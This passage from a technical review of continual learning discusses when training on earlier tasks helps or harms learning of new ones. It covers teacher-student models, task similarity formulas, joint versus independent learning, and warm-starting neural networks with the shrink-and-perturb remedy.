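Exact formulas are rare outside linear regression, but an inequality of the same form holds more widely. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, studied a learner that sees each example once, in random order, and takes one gradient step of size γ after each. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some μ > 0. Each step then tends to bring the weights closer to the current task's solution. After n examples, the expected squared distance to that solution is at most (1 − γμ)^n times its starting value, plus a term for the noise in the steps.

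To follow the distance to the solution of any task i while the learner trains on task t, they set q = 4(1 − γμ)^n and proved that

distance to w_i* after task t ≤ q × (distance to w_i* before task t) + (q + 2) × |w_t* − w_i*|² + V,

where all distances are expected squared distances and V is a noise term. Applying this recursion from the first task onwards gives a limit on the error of the sequential learner on task t:

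q^t × |w_t*|² + (q + 2) × the sum over earlier tasks i of q^(t−i) × |w_i* − w_t*|² + V × (1 − q^t)/(1 − q).

Dissimilar tasks again raise the bound, and recent ones raise it most if q is below 1. With γμ = 0.01 and 300 examples per task, q is about 0.2, the last task has a weight of 0.43, and the one before it has a weight of 0.08. With 100 examples, q is about 1.5 and the bound grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. This growth reflects the proof more than the learner's behavior, since the factor of 4 comes from two loose steps and the real shrinkage per task is at least a factor of (0.99)^100, or 0.37.

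Cao, Cheng and Shen point out that they bound only this learner's error, not the from-scratch baseline's, so they can't say whether earlier tasks help. Their experiments measured accuracy and forgetting but also left out the baseline.

Still, their starting inequality limits how far apart the two errors can be. Each learner's error lies between zero and (1 − γμ)^n times its own starting distance, plus noise. With 300 examples, the factor is 0.05, so apart from the noise term, training removes 95% of the effect that earlier tasks had on the starting point. On a bowl-shaped loss, helpful and harmful transfer both fade during training because the learner reaches the same solution from any starting point. The loss of a network with a hidden layer isn't bowl-shaped, and a bad starting point can do lasting damage.

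### Similar features, similar readout

When a network has a hidden layer, tasks can be similar in the features they use or in their *readouts*, the final step from features to answer. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives examples of both. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones can use the same features of the image, but they need different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout.

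Researchers use a *teacher-student* model to control the two separately. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the right answers for a task, and a second network, the student, learns from them. A new task is a new teacher, and the experimenter chooses how similar it is to the old one.

*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) derives a short formula for a linear version. Every example starts from a few hidden variables s. The input is one mixture of them, x = As, and the target is another, y = Bs. The student is given only x and y and learns a matrix that maps x to y. The feature similarity ρ_a is the correlation between the entries of the two tasks' A matrices, and the readout similarity ρ_b is the same for B. Both correlations lie between 0 and 1, and x has far more entries than s.

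Suppose the student has learned task 1 perfectly and gets an input from task 2.

1. The new input resembles the old inputs only to the degree ρ_a, so the student's output is about ρ_a × B₁s.
2. The right answer is B₂s. In units where the target has an average square of 1, the average squared error is 1 − 2ρ_aρ_b + ρ_a².
3. A student that has learned nothing and outputs zero has an error of 1.

The gain from task 1 is therefore

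transfer = ρ_a × (2ρ_b − ρ_a).

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity 0.2 | Readout similarity 0.5 | Readout similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.65 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | +0.16 | +0.80 |
| 1.0 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.80 |

More readout similarity always helps, unless the features are completely unrelated. More feature similarity helps only until it equals the readout similarity, and transfer becomes negative once feature similarity is more than twice the readout similarity. This happens because familiar inputs produce a strong output, which is wrong if the readout has changed. When the features are identical, the readout similarity has to exceed 0.5 for transfer to be positive. The break-even point is the same in linear regression, where the inputs of all tasks come from one distribution.

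In the distance bounds, different inputs and different labels each add a penalty. In Hiratani's model, different inputs instead reduce the harm from different labels. Hiratani uses this by switching off a random set of inputs for each task. If a share α stays on, ρ_a in the formula becomes αρ_a. With identical features and a readout similarity of 0.2, keeping a fifth of the inputs raises transfer from −0.60 to +0.04. But the best α depends on similarities that a learner may not know. If all combinations of similarities are equally likely, the best α is ¾, which raises average transfer only from 0.167 to 0.188.

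Hiratani also tested the prediction on scrambled digits with hidden variables. When the link between the hidden variables and the answer changed, transfer fell below zero, as the formula predicts. These results all concern the zero-shot measure (a). Given unlimited data, the linear student learns task 2 perfectly from any starting point, so its final performance shows neither positive nor negative transfer.

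### A head start that turns into a trap

Nonlinear students don't always recover. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the student had two hidden units and each teacher had one. The student kept its hidden layer when the task changed but got a new output layer. It trained on the first task for a million steps, with a new random example at each step. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the expected error at each step, and simulations with 10,000 inputs closely matched them.

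Right after the switch to the second teacher, students whose two teachers were more similar reduced their error faster. All the students then reached a plateau, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers left it and brought their error down towards zero. The rest stayed there for as long as the experiment ran, even though the same student has no trouble learning the second task from random weights. The old weights are about as good as random ones for an unrelated task, but for a partly related task they are biased towards the first teacher's feature, and the student doesn't overcome that bias.

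Lee and colleagues measure transfer as the fall in error since the task changed, rather than by comparison with a from-scratch baseline. But their remark about random weights implies that measure (b) would be negative for the stuck students, even though similarity gave them a faster start.

In a second set of simulations, Lee and colleagues used a student with 250 hidden units and teachers with 1,000 so that they could vary the readout as well. At first, transfer depended roughly on the sum of feature similarity and readout similarity. Later the pattern was less regular, but except when tasks had nearly the same features and readout, transfer was slightly better with moderate readout similarity and low feature similarity.

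Transfer also depended on readout similarity when the two teachers had identical features, even though the student gets a new output layer for the second task and doesn't reuse the old readout. Lee and colleagues suspect that the old readout affects which features the student learns. In gradient descent, each change to a hidden unit's input weights is multiplied by that unit's output weight. Suppose both tasks use the same two features, A and B, and the first task's answer depends almost entirely on A. The student will represent A well and B badly. If the second task depends almost entirely on B, the new output layer must rely on a poorly learned feature. This explanation is plausible but not proven, and transfer didn't simply rise with readout similarity.

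### Inherited weights that amplify noise

A learner may also copy only part of an old network. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, proved when this helps and when it harms for a two-layer convolutional network with yes-or-no labels. One part of each input contains a signal, whose sign gives the label, and the other contains random noise. The signal is u + v₁ in the source task and u + v₂ in the target task, so the tasks share u. The learner trains a network on N₁ source examples, copies a fraction α of its filters into a new network, sets the rest at random, and trains the new network on N₂ target examples.

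Without copying, the test error gets close to the best possible if N₂ × (|u + v₂|/σ)⁴ is larger than about d, where σ is the noise level and d the size of each input part. If it is much smaller, the error is at least 10%. When the noise is the same in both tasks, the effect of copying amounts to replacing N₂ in this condition by

(α² × N₁² × s + N₂²) / (α² × N₁ + N₂), where s = (|u|/|u + v₂|)⁴.

This can be read as an effective number of target examples, much like measure (d). With 1,000 source examples, 100 target examples and half of the filters copied, the effective number is about 740 if the whole target signal is shared (s = 1) and about 29 if none of it is (s = 0). Ignoring constants, copying neither helps nor hurts when the shared signal is 56% as strong as the whole.

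The numerator of the formula is the strength of the network's response to the signal, and the denominator is the strength of its response to noise. Training on the source task makes the copied filters large. If the shared signal is weak, these filters barely increase the response to the signal, but they amplify the noise in every new input. More source data then makes transfer worse. With nothing shared and 10,000 source examples, the 100 target examples are only as useful as about four. A cleaner source task does similar damage for the same reason.

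The formal result on harm is narrower than this calculation. Yuan and colleagues proved that copying hurts if

(|u + v₂|/|u|)² ≥ α × N₁ × σ₂² / (N₂ × σ₁²) ≥ a large constant,

with σ₁ and σ₂ as the noise levels of the source and target tasks. In the example the middle quantity is 5, so the shared signal must be at most 45% as strong as the whole, and the theorem doesn't say whether 5 is large enough.

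Yuan and colleagues confirmed the harm in a simulation with no shared signal, where the network with copied filters had lower test accuracy than one trained from scratch. On photographs they found only gains. On 20 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image network trained from scratch reached 68.35% accuracy. With weights copied from a network trained on 40 other classes it reached 70.95%, and with 80 other classes 80.35%. All the classes were photographs of the same kind, so they presumably had a lot in common. They didn't test a pair of real tasks with a weak shared signal, so it isn't clear how often the harmful case occurs in practice.

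### People and networks on the same tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and neural networks the same sequence of tasks: A, then B, then A again. In task A, participants learned where six imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped dial in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter location was the same angle away from its summer location, for example 120 degrees clockwise. Task B had six new plants. Its angle was the same as in task A for 103 participants, differed by 30 degrees for 101, and differed by 180 degrees for another 101. Nobody told participants that the task had changed.

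Holton and colleagues also trained a two-layer linear network for each of the 305 participants, using the same plants in the same order as that participant saw them. They scored accuracy as 1 − (error / 180°), so random guessing averages 0.5. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B.

Participants did better at the start of task B when its rule was similar to task A's. The change in accuracy was about 0.24 better in the group with the same angle than in the group whose angle changed by 180 degrees, and about 0.18 better in the group with a 30-degree change. The networks showed the same order with much larger gaps, of 0.94 and 0.80. The networks evidently kept using the old angle, which is nearly right after a 30-degree change and as wrong as possible after a 180-degree change. Their first answers after the 180-degree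 change were therefore far worse than random guessing, whereas people's were spread widely around the dial.

Back on task A, the order was reversed. Holton and colleagues withheld feedback on winter locations and estimated how often each learner used the angle from task B by mistake. After a 30-degree change, the networks used the new angle all the time, and after a 180-degree change they never did. People with the 30-degree change also made the mistake more often than people with the 180-degree change, though the difference was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. (This comparison leaves out the 14% who never learned the rule of task B.)

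The trade-off comes from how the networks stored the two tasks in their hidden layers. When the angle was the same or similar, the network stored the new plants in the same two dimensions as the old ones. That made task B quick to learn, but adjusting for the new angle also changed the answers for the old plants. When the angle changed by 180 degrees, training stalled before the network stored the new plants in two further dimensions at right angles to the first. This preserved the old rule, but the rule had done little to help the network learn task B.

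Among people whose angle had changed by 30 degrees, the mistakes fell into two clusters. Holton and colleagues could classify 80 of these people. They call the 38 who used the new angle on the old plants *lumpers* and the 42 who returned to the old angle *splitters*.

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on moving to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 |
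| Accuracy on summer locations, which they had to memorise | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Plants correctly assigned to the first or second half | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were worse at memorising, so they weren't just trying harder. Networks that differed only in the size of their initial weights could reproduce the two groups. Those with small initial weights represented both tasks in the same dimensions and behaved like lumpers, while those with large ones kept the tasks nearly at right angles and behaved like splitters. So the same degree of similarity between two tasks can produce much more transfer in some learners than in others. It is unknown whether someone who lumps in this game would also lump in another, and without recordings of brain activity, the networks can only be said to match people's behaviour.

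### Tasks that look alike

Addition, subtraction and multiplication seem similar, particularly when a network gets the same pairs of numbers for each and picks its answer from the same list. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 31, where only the remainder after dividing by 31 counts, so 20 + 15 = 4. They then retrained the networks on another operation and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90%.

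| New operation | From scratch | After addition, ordinary training | After addition, all neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 1,410 epochs | 640 | 1,540 |
| Multiplication | 1,200 epochs | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The last column is for networks trained with an adjustment that makes the learning signal equally strong for every neuron. Sager and colleagues tried intermediate strengths of this adjustment too. After training at any of these strengths, networks took between 1,800 and 2,020 epochs to learn multiplication, at least 50% more than when starting from scratch.

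The reason lies in how the networks add. They represent each number as an angle on a circle, as on a clock with 31 hours, and add the angles. They use several such circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. Subtraction uses the same angles but combines them differently. Multiplication doesn't work on these circles. It can be turned into addition, because modulo 31 every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. But arranging the numbers by exponent puts them in the order 1, 3, 9, 27, 19 and so on, which is useless for adding. Sager and colleagues didn't examine how their networks multiply, but a network that has arranged its numbers for addition would have to rearrange them. Some of the delay may also come from damage that earlier training does regardless of the next task.

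Shared angles alone weren't enough to speed up learning. The networks with all neurons in use had them too and still learned subtraction no faster than from scratch. After ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues removed them, accuracy on addition didn't drop, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. These neurons account for about two thirds of the advantage over the networks with all neurons in use. Learning a new way to combine the angles apparently requires neurons that aren't already used for the old one.

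Tasks that change only the readout were the easiest. The networks learned a + b + 7 and a version of addition with scrambled answers 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch, with or without idle neurons. Under Hiratani's formula, transfer is worst when the features are familiar and the readout changes. But the formula applies before any training on the new task, and these networks only had to relabel answers they could already tell apart.

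Choosing a task by zero-shot accuracy would have led to the wrong choice here. A network that adds perfectly gets 31 of the 961 possible pairs right on subtraction and 30 on multiplication, both by coincidence, but none on a + b + 7.

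## Does remembering old tasks help with new ones?

In early experiments with neural networks, Wołczyk and colleagues ran seven methods on their sequence of robot-arm tasks, and many of the methods that prevented forgetting reduced forward transfer. This is probably because these methods limit how much the network can change, which also slows down learning new tasks. In principle, forgetting less should improve forward transfer, because a learner can only reuse what it still has. The sequential feature methods depend on this, since they never discard a useful feature.

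### Testing the features separately

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, attribute this result to how earlier studies measured transfer. Those studies scored the learner during or after training on the new task, as measures (b) and (c) do. But protecting old tasks limits how much the learner can change as it trains, as elastic weight consolidation did with the tumour scans. A low score on the new task can therefore mean that the old features are useless for it, or only that the learner couldn't adapt them freely.

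Chen and colleagues separate the two with a few-shot *probe*, which they run each time a task ends:

1. They copy the network and freeze its features.
2. They draw k labelled examples per class from the next task, with k between 5 and 100.
3. They fit a new linear final layer to these examples, on top of the frozen features.
4. They record the copy's accuracy on the next task's test images and discard it. The original network then learns the next task in its usual way, from all the data.

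The forward transfer score is the average of these accuracies over the sequence. The measure of forgetting is backward transfer, averaged over every stage of the sequence, and a negative value means the network has forgotten.

They built six benchmarks from photographs. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five classes or five tasks of twenty, and ImageNet, a much larger collection, into a hundred tasks of ten classes. The other two came from CLEAR, which has photographs of the same 10 or 100 classes taken from 2005 to 2014, with one task per year.

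The methods ranged from plain sequential training, which does nothing about forgetting, to joint training on all the data so far. Two methods fell in between: replay, which mixes in a few stored examples per class, and A-GEM, which adjusts any update that would raise the loss on stored examples. The last method, a version of the meta-learning method FOMAML, uses all the old data and trains the network so that a few gradient steps on some examples of a task improve its answers on other examples of that task.

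Chen and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between remembering and probe accuracy across methods and repeated runs, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. They did this for several values of k, starting either from random weights or from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Of the 33 correlations, 26 were above 0.5. They were highest for CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks (0.86 to 0.92) and lowest for CIFAR-100 in five tasks (0.16 to 0.62). Results were similar when they fine-tuned the whole copy instead of only its final layer, except that the five-task correlations dropped to between 0.16 and 0.38.

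Even elastic weight consolidation did better than plain training on this test. On CIFAR-10, it cut average forgetting from 32 points to 22 and raised probe accuracy with ten examples per class from 71.6% to 74.3%, although the uncertainty is nearly as large as the accuracy gain.

Chen and colleagues suspect that networks that forget less have more varied features, with different classes far apart and images of the same class close together. On all six benchmarks, networks that remembered more tended to score higher on a measure of this variety, but on the three CIFAR benchmarks the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

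One method, which fits the new final layer alone before training the whole pre-trained network on a task, did not follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10 it forgot more than FOMAML (3.4 points versus 1.4), but its probe accuracy was higher. Chen and colleagues found that it had kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, which they also count as remembering. That seems reasonable, though they introduced the ImageNet comparison to explain an exception. The method also used a learning rate ten times lower than the others, so its features probably changed less overall.

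### What the probe leaves out

The probe doesn't measure how well the learner itself learns the new task. Chen and colleagues report this separately, as the accuracy on each task just after training on it. In the table, a positive change on old tasks means that later training improved performance on them.

| Method | ImageNet: change on old tasks | ImageNet: accuracy just after learning | CLEAR, 100 classes: change on old tasks | CLEAR, 100 classes: accuracy just after learning |
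|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −54.6 | 72.2% | +5.1 | 47.3% |
| A-GEM | −50.5 | 71.7% | +4.9 | 47.3% |
| Replay | −27.6 | 69.7% | +5.5 | 47.0% |
| Joint training | −16.8 | 73.6% | +8.7 | 50.9% |
| FOMAML | −10.6 | 71.9% | +9.2 | 52.1% |

On ImageNet, the methods differ by 44 points in how much they forget but by only 4 in how well they learn each new task, and the one that forgets least learns slightly worse than plain sequential training. On CLEAR, where the same classes return every year, the two methods that forget least do learn new tasks better, by 4 to 5 points. So features that give better results when a new task has only a few examples don't necessarily do so when it has many.

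The score also has no baseline, so it can't separate the effect of earlier learning from the ease of the new task. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* uses a similar probe but subtracts a baseline, so a positive score indicates a gain.

A correlation across methods also doesn't prove that remembering causes the better features. Joint training and FOMAML could learn from all the old data, while plain sequential training had none of it. FOMAML also trains directly for quick adaptation, which is close to what the probe tests. Storing more examples for replay usually reduced forgetting and improved the probe score together, which is more convincing evidence because the method stayed the same.

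Chen and colleagues argue that the probe is a better fit for foundation models, the large pre-trained models that many users fine-tune for their own purposes. The developer of such a model doesn't know the later tasks in advance, and a user who fine-tunes a copy has no reason to preserve performance on earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues accept that remembering would probably hurt if tasks conflicted, but in their experience conflicting tasks are very rare.

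### When old data gets in the way

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue against trying to remember everything. They propose that a learner should aim for the best average performance over its whole lifetime, given limited computation. Under this goal, information that will never be useful again has no value, so losing it isn't "catastrophic".

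They don't recommend always starting afresh either. In their example, a program predicts electricity prices by training a new model from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. It keeps up with the market, but it wastes the computation spent on the old model and can never learn a skill that takes more than a year of data.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, use this goal to compare two extreme learners:

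- In *joint-task learning*, the learner keeps its weights from task to task and trains on a mixture of data from all tasks so far, weighted by their length.
- In *independent-task learning*, the learner trains only on the current task and resets its weights at the start of each one. It is the from-scratch baseline.

Both make the same number of updates with the same amount of data per update. In the tenth of ten equally long tasks, the joint learner therefore spends nine tenths of its effort on old tasks. Lanzillota and colleagues regard most methods against forgetting as approximations of joint learning. (Meng and colleagues note that replay has almost always served to protect old tasks, and they use it to help the new one instead.)

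The *transfer efficiency* on a task is the independent learner's average error during training minus the joint learner's. In terms of accuracy, this is the area under the joint learner's learning curve minus the area under the independent learner's, which is the numerator of measure (c).

To split it into parts, suppose that each learner's error would eventually settle at some level if the task went on forever. *Instability* is the joint learner's settled error minus the independent learner's. It is positive if old data permanently pull the joint learner away from the best answer to the current task. The *transient error* is how far a learner's error lies above its settled level, averaged over the task. For either learner,

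average error = settled error + transient error.

Subtracting the joint learner's average error from the independent learner's gives

transfer efficiency = −instability + (independent learner's transient error − joint learner's transient error).

Old experience usually gives the joint learner a head start, which makes the bracket positive. But a head start matters less in a longer task. Let N be the number of steps per task, and multiply each transient error by N to get the *cumulative* transient error, the total excess over the task. Once a learner has settled, this total stops growing. So

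transfer efficiency = (difference in cumulative transient error) / N − instability.

If instability is positive, this reaches zero at the *critical task duration*:

N = (difference in cumulative transient error) / instability.

Suppose the fresh learner's error averages 0.3 above its settled level for the first 1,000 steps, a cumulative transient error of 300. The joint learner's cumulative transient error is 60, but its error settles 0.04 higher than the fresh learner's. The break-even point is (300 − 60)/0.04 = 6,000 steps per task. With 3,000 steps per task, the joint learner's average error is lower by 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. With 12,000 steps it is higher by 0.02, and for very long tasks the gap approaches 0.04.

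The derivation requires that both learners settle and that their cumulative transient errors grow more slowly than the task length. If instability is zero or negative, there is no break-even point, and the argument does not imply that remembering ever becomes harmful.

A learner that trains only on the current task but keeps its old weights (a *warm start*) has a shorter transient than the fresh learner. If it settles at the same level, its instability is the same and only the numerator, the cumulative transient error, changes. If that error were 120 instead of 300, remembering the old data would stop being worthwhile after 1,500 steps.

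### Tests on photographs and robot arms

Lanzillota and colleagues ran both learners on three benchmarks. The first, CLEAR with 100 classes, changes slowly. The second is a sequence of five unrelated image collections, showing cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. In the third, a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, from easiest to hardest.

| Benchmark | Independent learner's average | Joint learner's average | Transfer efficiency |
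|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, 3,000 steps per task | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| Five unrelated collections, 3,000 steps per task | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| Ten robot tasks, 500 epochs per task | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

The averages are test accuracy for the photographs and success rate for the robot arm. Dividing the three results by headroom, as in measure (c), gives roughly +0.40, −0.08 and −0.49.

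On CLEAR, the advantage of remembering fell to +0.151 with 6,000 steps per task, +0.11 with 9,000 and +0.10 with 12,000. Instability was close to zero once the fresh network had enough time to converge, so the theory predicts that the advantage shrinks towards zero but stays positive.

It shrank more slowly than the 1/N decline Lanzillota and colleagues describe, though, which would have brought 0.216 down to about 0.054 at 12,000 steps. The difference in cumulative transient error grew from about 440 to about 1,130 instead of staying constant. This is probably because the learning rate fell gradually over each task, on a schedule that stretched with the task's length, so the networks took longer to settle in longer tasks. With an instability of 0.04, the break-even formula therefore gives a critical duration of about 11,000 steps from the measurements at 3,000 steps, but about 28,000 from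 those at 12,000.

On the other two benchmarks, remembering old tasks already hurt at the shortest task length tested, so none of the three shows the predicted switch from help to harm. The switch did appear in simulations of slowly drifting linear tasks.

The result for the five unrelated collections depends on a design choice. All five tasks shared one final layer with 30 outputs, so the same output stood for a car model, an aircraft, a texture, a dish and a breed of pet. The joint learner had to distinguish all five meanings, while the fresh one needed only one. By contrast, Chen and colleagues gave each task its own final layer whenever the classes changed. The estimated instability was 0.017, less than half of the total loss of 0.040. If the two figures are comparable, the rest came from slower learning, so the joint learner had no head start.

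For the robot arm, the estimated instability was 0.252, enough to explain the whole loss. The joint learner had to divide its 500 updates per epoch among up to ten tasks. It collected five times as much practice per epoch as the independent learner, but also spread that practice over all the tasks it had met. In paired training, closing a drawer went better alongside almost any other task, pushing an object mostly went worse, and often one task in a pair gained while the other lost.

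Wołczyk and colleagues had found much less harm with tasks from the same collection. When they trained an arm on one task and then on another, without any of the old data, they saw only a few cases of negative transfer, all small. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training budgets, but it suggests that the damage comes more from rehearsing old tasks on a fixed budget than from having learned them.

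Lanzillota and colleagues also controlled the amount of conflict directly in CIFAR-10. In some sequences they scrambled a central patch of the images in each task, and in others they mislabeled a share of each task's training images. Instability rose from 0.014 with 10% wrong labels to 0.137 with 50%. As conflict increased, the whole curve of transfer efficiency against task length moved down, as the formula predicts.

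### How fast the world moves

Whether instability is large depends on how the tasks change over time. Lanzillota and colleagues describe this by the *growth rate* ψ(k), which is how the expected squared distance of task k's solution from the origin grows with k. They consider three kinds of environment:

- In a bounded environment, the solutions stay within a fixed region, and ψ(k) is constant.
- In a diffusing environment, each solution is a random step away from the last, and ψ(k) grows like k.
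- In a drifting environment, the solutions move steadily in one direction, and ψ(k) grows like k².

Their theorem gives the size of each part of the transfer efficiency, up to constants. Instability grows like ψ(k). The fresh learner's transient error grows like ψ(k)/N. The joint learner's transient error is at most of order ψ(k)/k² plus the growth of ψ from one task to the next, which is small by comparison for late tasks. So remembering helps with late tasks if

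instability < constant × (squared distance from the fresh learner's start to the solution) / N.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the loss is half the squared distance to the task's solution, the step size is 0.01, and there is no noise. If the tasks are equally long, the joint learner settles at the average of all the solutions so far. The table shows the expected squared distances to the solution of the hundredth task.

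| Environment | From zero, where the fresh learner starts | From the average of all solutions | From the previous solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded: scattered around 3 with variance 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Diffusing: random steps with variance 1 | 100 | 32.8 | 1 |
| Drifting: one unit per task | 10,000 | 2,450 | 1 |

Based on the first two columns of distances, the joint learner beats the fresh one for tasks of up to about 500 steps in the bounded environment, 145 in the diffusing one and 200 in the drifting one. Remembering can help even in an environment that never returns to its past, because the fresh learner restarts from zero every time and each task is further from zero than the last. The instability and the disadvantage of starting again grow at the same rate, so the task length at which the two learners do equally well stays about the same however far the tasks have moved.

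The last column shows how much this depends on the baseline. In the drifting environment with 100 steps per task, the average loss on the hundredth task is about 2,200 for the fresh learner, about 1,225 for the joint learner, and about 0.5 for a warm-start learner that trains only on the current task.

Lanzillota and colleagues include this kind of learner in a broader family of learners that train on the last W tasks and keep their weights. In simulations of a diffusing environment, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 for ten steps, 2 for a hundred and 1 for a thousand. With the best window, the learner did at least as well as both extremes. According to their analysis, the ideal window is as long as possible in a bounded environment and a single task in a drifting one. The bounded case must assume fairly short tasks, because the solutions still differ there.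 Instability is therefore positive, and the critical task duration applies.

The theorem assumes that every task has a quadratic, bowl-shaped loss, that the bowls' axes line up across tasks, that no direction is too flat or too steep, that the learner takes small steps of constant size, and that the gradient noise doesn't change during training. Lanzillota and colleagues derive versions without the conditions on axes and flatness, and in simulations misaligned axes hardly moved the break-even line.

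The assumption of a quadratic loss is harder to drop, because in a deep network the distance between two sets of weights no longer measures how different two tasks are. In simulations of deep linear networks that could represent exactly the same functions, just scaling the weights and learning rates differently changed instability by several orders of magnitude. So nobody could work out the critical duration for a real network from its tasks alone.

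### Where the two sides differ

The two groups agree on CLEAR, the only benchmark they share. Each year's data there resembles the previous year's, and remembering helped by either measure. They disagree about unrelated tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Chen and colleagues measure how useful the features are to a copy of the network that can adapt freely and has few examples. Lanzillota and colleagues measure how well the learner performs throughout training, when it has a fixed budget and must keep rehearsing, so a network with better features could easily have a worse running average.

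They also make different assumptions about the future. Joint learning is the right choice if future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, as in Baxter's environment. Chen and colleagues think most practical tasks are at least somewhat related, so they expect old knowledge to stay useful. Lanzillota and colleagues allow for worlds that change permanently. They have proved only that remembering everything isn't always best, and they accept the usual emphasis on memory where it matters for reasons other than current performance.

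To distinguish between the two views, an experiment would have to separate the effect of remembering old tasks before a new one starts from the effect of rehearsing them during it. One learner would train jointly on all its tasks until a new one arrives, and then a copy of it would train on the new task alone, with a new final layer and no old data. The experimenter would compare this copy with a learner that rehearses throughout, a warm-start learner that has never rehearsed, and a newly initialized learner. Each would get the same number of updates on the new task. The experimenter would vary the length of the tasks and how closely they are related, and record both the probe score and the running average.

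If the first learner beats the warm-start learner even on the five unrelated collections, then remembering produces better features, and rehearsal causes the harm that Lanzillota and colleagues found. If it doesn't, the old tasks contained nothing useful for the new ones, and a high probe score on such tasks means little.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned whole copies, but with at most 100 examples per class. Lanzillota and colleagues left the warm-start learner out of their benchmarks, naming it as future work. That learner might also do worse than the theory predicts, because the theory assumes that training from old weights can still reach the same solution as training from fresh ones, and networks can lose some of their ability to learn as they train.

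## Why trained networks sometimes learn worse than fresh ones

A trained network can do worse than a fresh one on a new task because the earlier task taught it something that is wrong for the new one, like a typist's habit of hitting Z for Y after switching keyboard layouts. It can also do worse because long training, whatever the task, leaves the weights in a condition from which gradient descent makes poor progress on any new task.

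Experiments can tell these explanations apart. If the earlier task taught the network something wrong for the new one, the harm should depend on which task came first and disappear when the two tasks are the same. Harm from the condition of the weights should appear even when the tasks are the same, and it should grow with more training.

### One task in two instalments

The simplest experiment uses a single task, which rules out the possibility that earlier training taught the network the wrong lesson. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a set of training images at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half until it converged, then on all the images. They compared this warm-started network with one trained on all the images from random weights.

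They ran 18 such comparisons, with three kinds of model, three image collections and two optimisers (plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight). The warm-started model had lower accuracy on held-out images in 17 of them and tied in the other. Some of the results were:

| Model and optimiser | Images | Fresh | Warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, plain | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
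| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | House numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Warm-started and fresh residual networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images equally well, so the warm start harmed only performance on new images. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost at most 0.9 points from the warm start.

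Tuning the training settings didn't fix the warm start. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both phases. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so they had lost the benefit of the earlier training. A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to hurt accuracy. Penalising large weights didn't close the gap, because it helped fresh networks too. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the warm-started network trained much faster at every stage, but its accuracy fell further behind as the data grew.

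Ash and Adams trace the problem to the gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new ones produce much larger gradients. Their remedy, *shrink and perturb*, changes every weight before each new round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has three layers of weights, no constant terms, and hidden units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For an old image, it scores the right class 5 points above the only other class, which gives a probability of 99.3%. The gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to the remaining 0.7%. Multiplying all the weights by 0.6 multiplies the scores by 0.6³, or 0.216, so the lead shrinks to 1.08 points and the probability to 74.6%. The network still gives the same answer, but the gradient with respect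 to the scores is 38 times larger, so old images like this one influence training again.

With λ = 0.6, the residual network matched the accuracy of fresh networks on the stream of images and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than fresh networks. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking took much longer and didn't fully close the gap. Shrinking only the last layer didn't fully close it either.

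Ash and Adams also trained networks on one image collection and then on part of another. The earlier training often helped when that part was small and hurt when it was large, much as English pre-training stopped helping small models learn Python. For some pairs of dissimilar collections, a fresh network did better at every size. Ash and Adams couldn't predict the size at which earlier training would start to hurt, but pre-trained networks shrunk with λ = 0.3 did at least as well as the better of a fresh network and an unshrunk pre-trained one.

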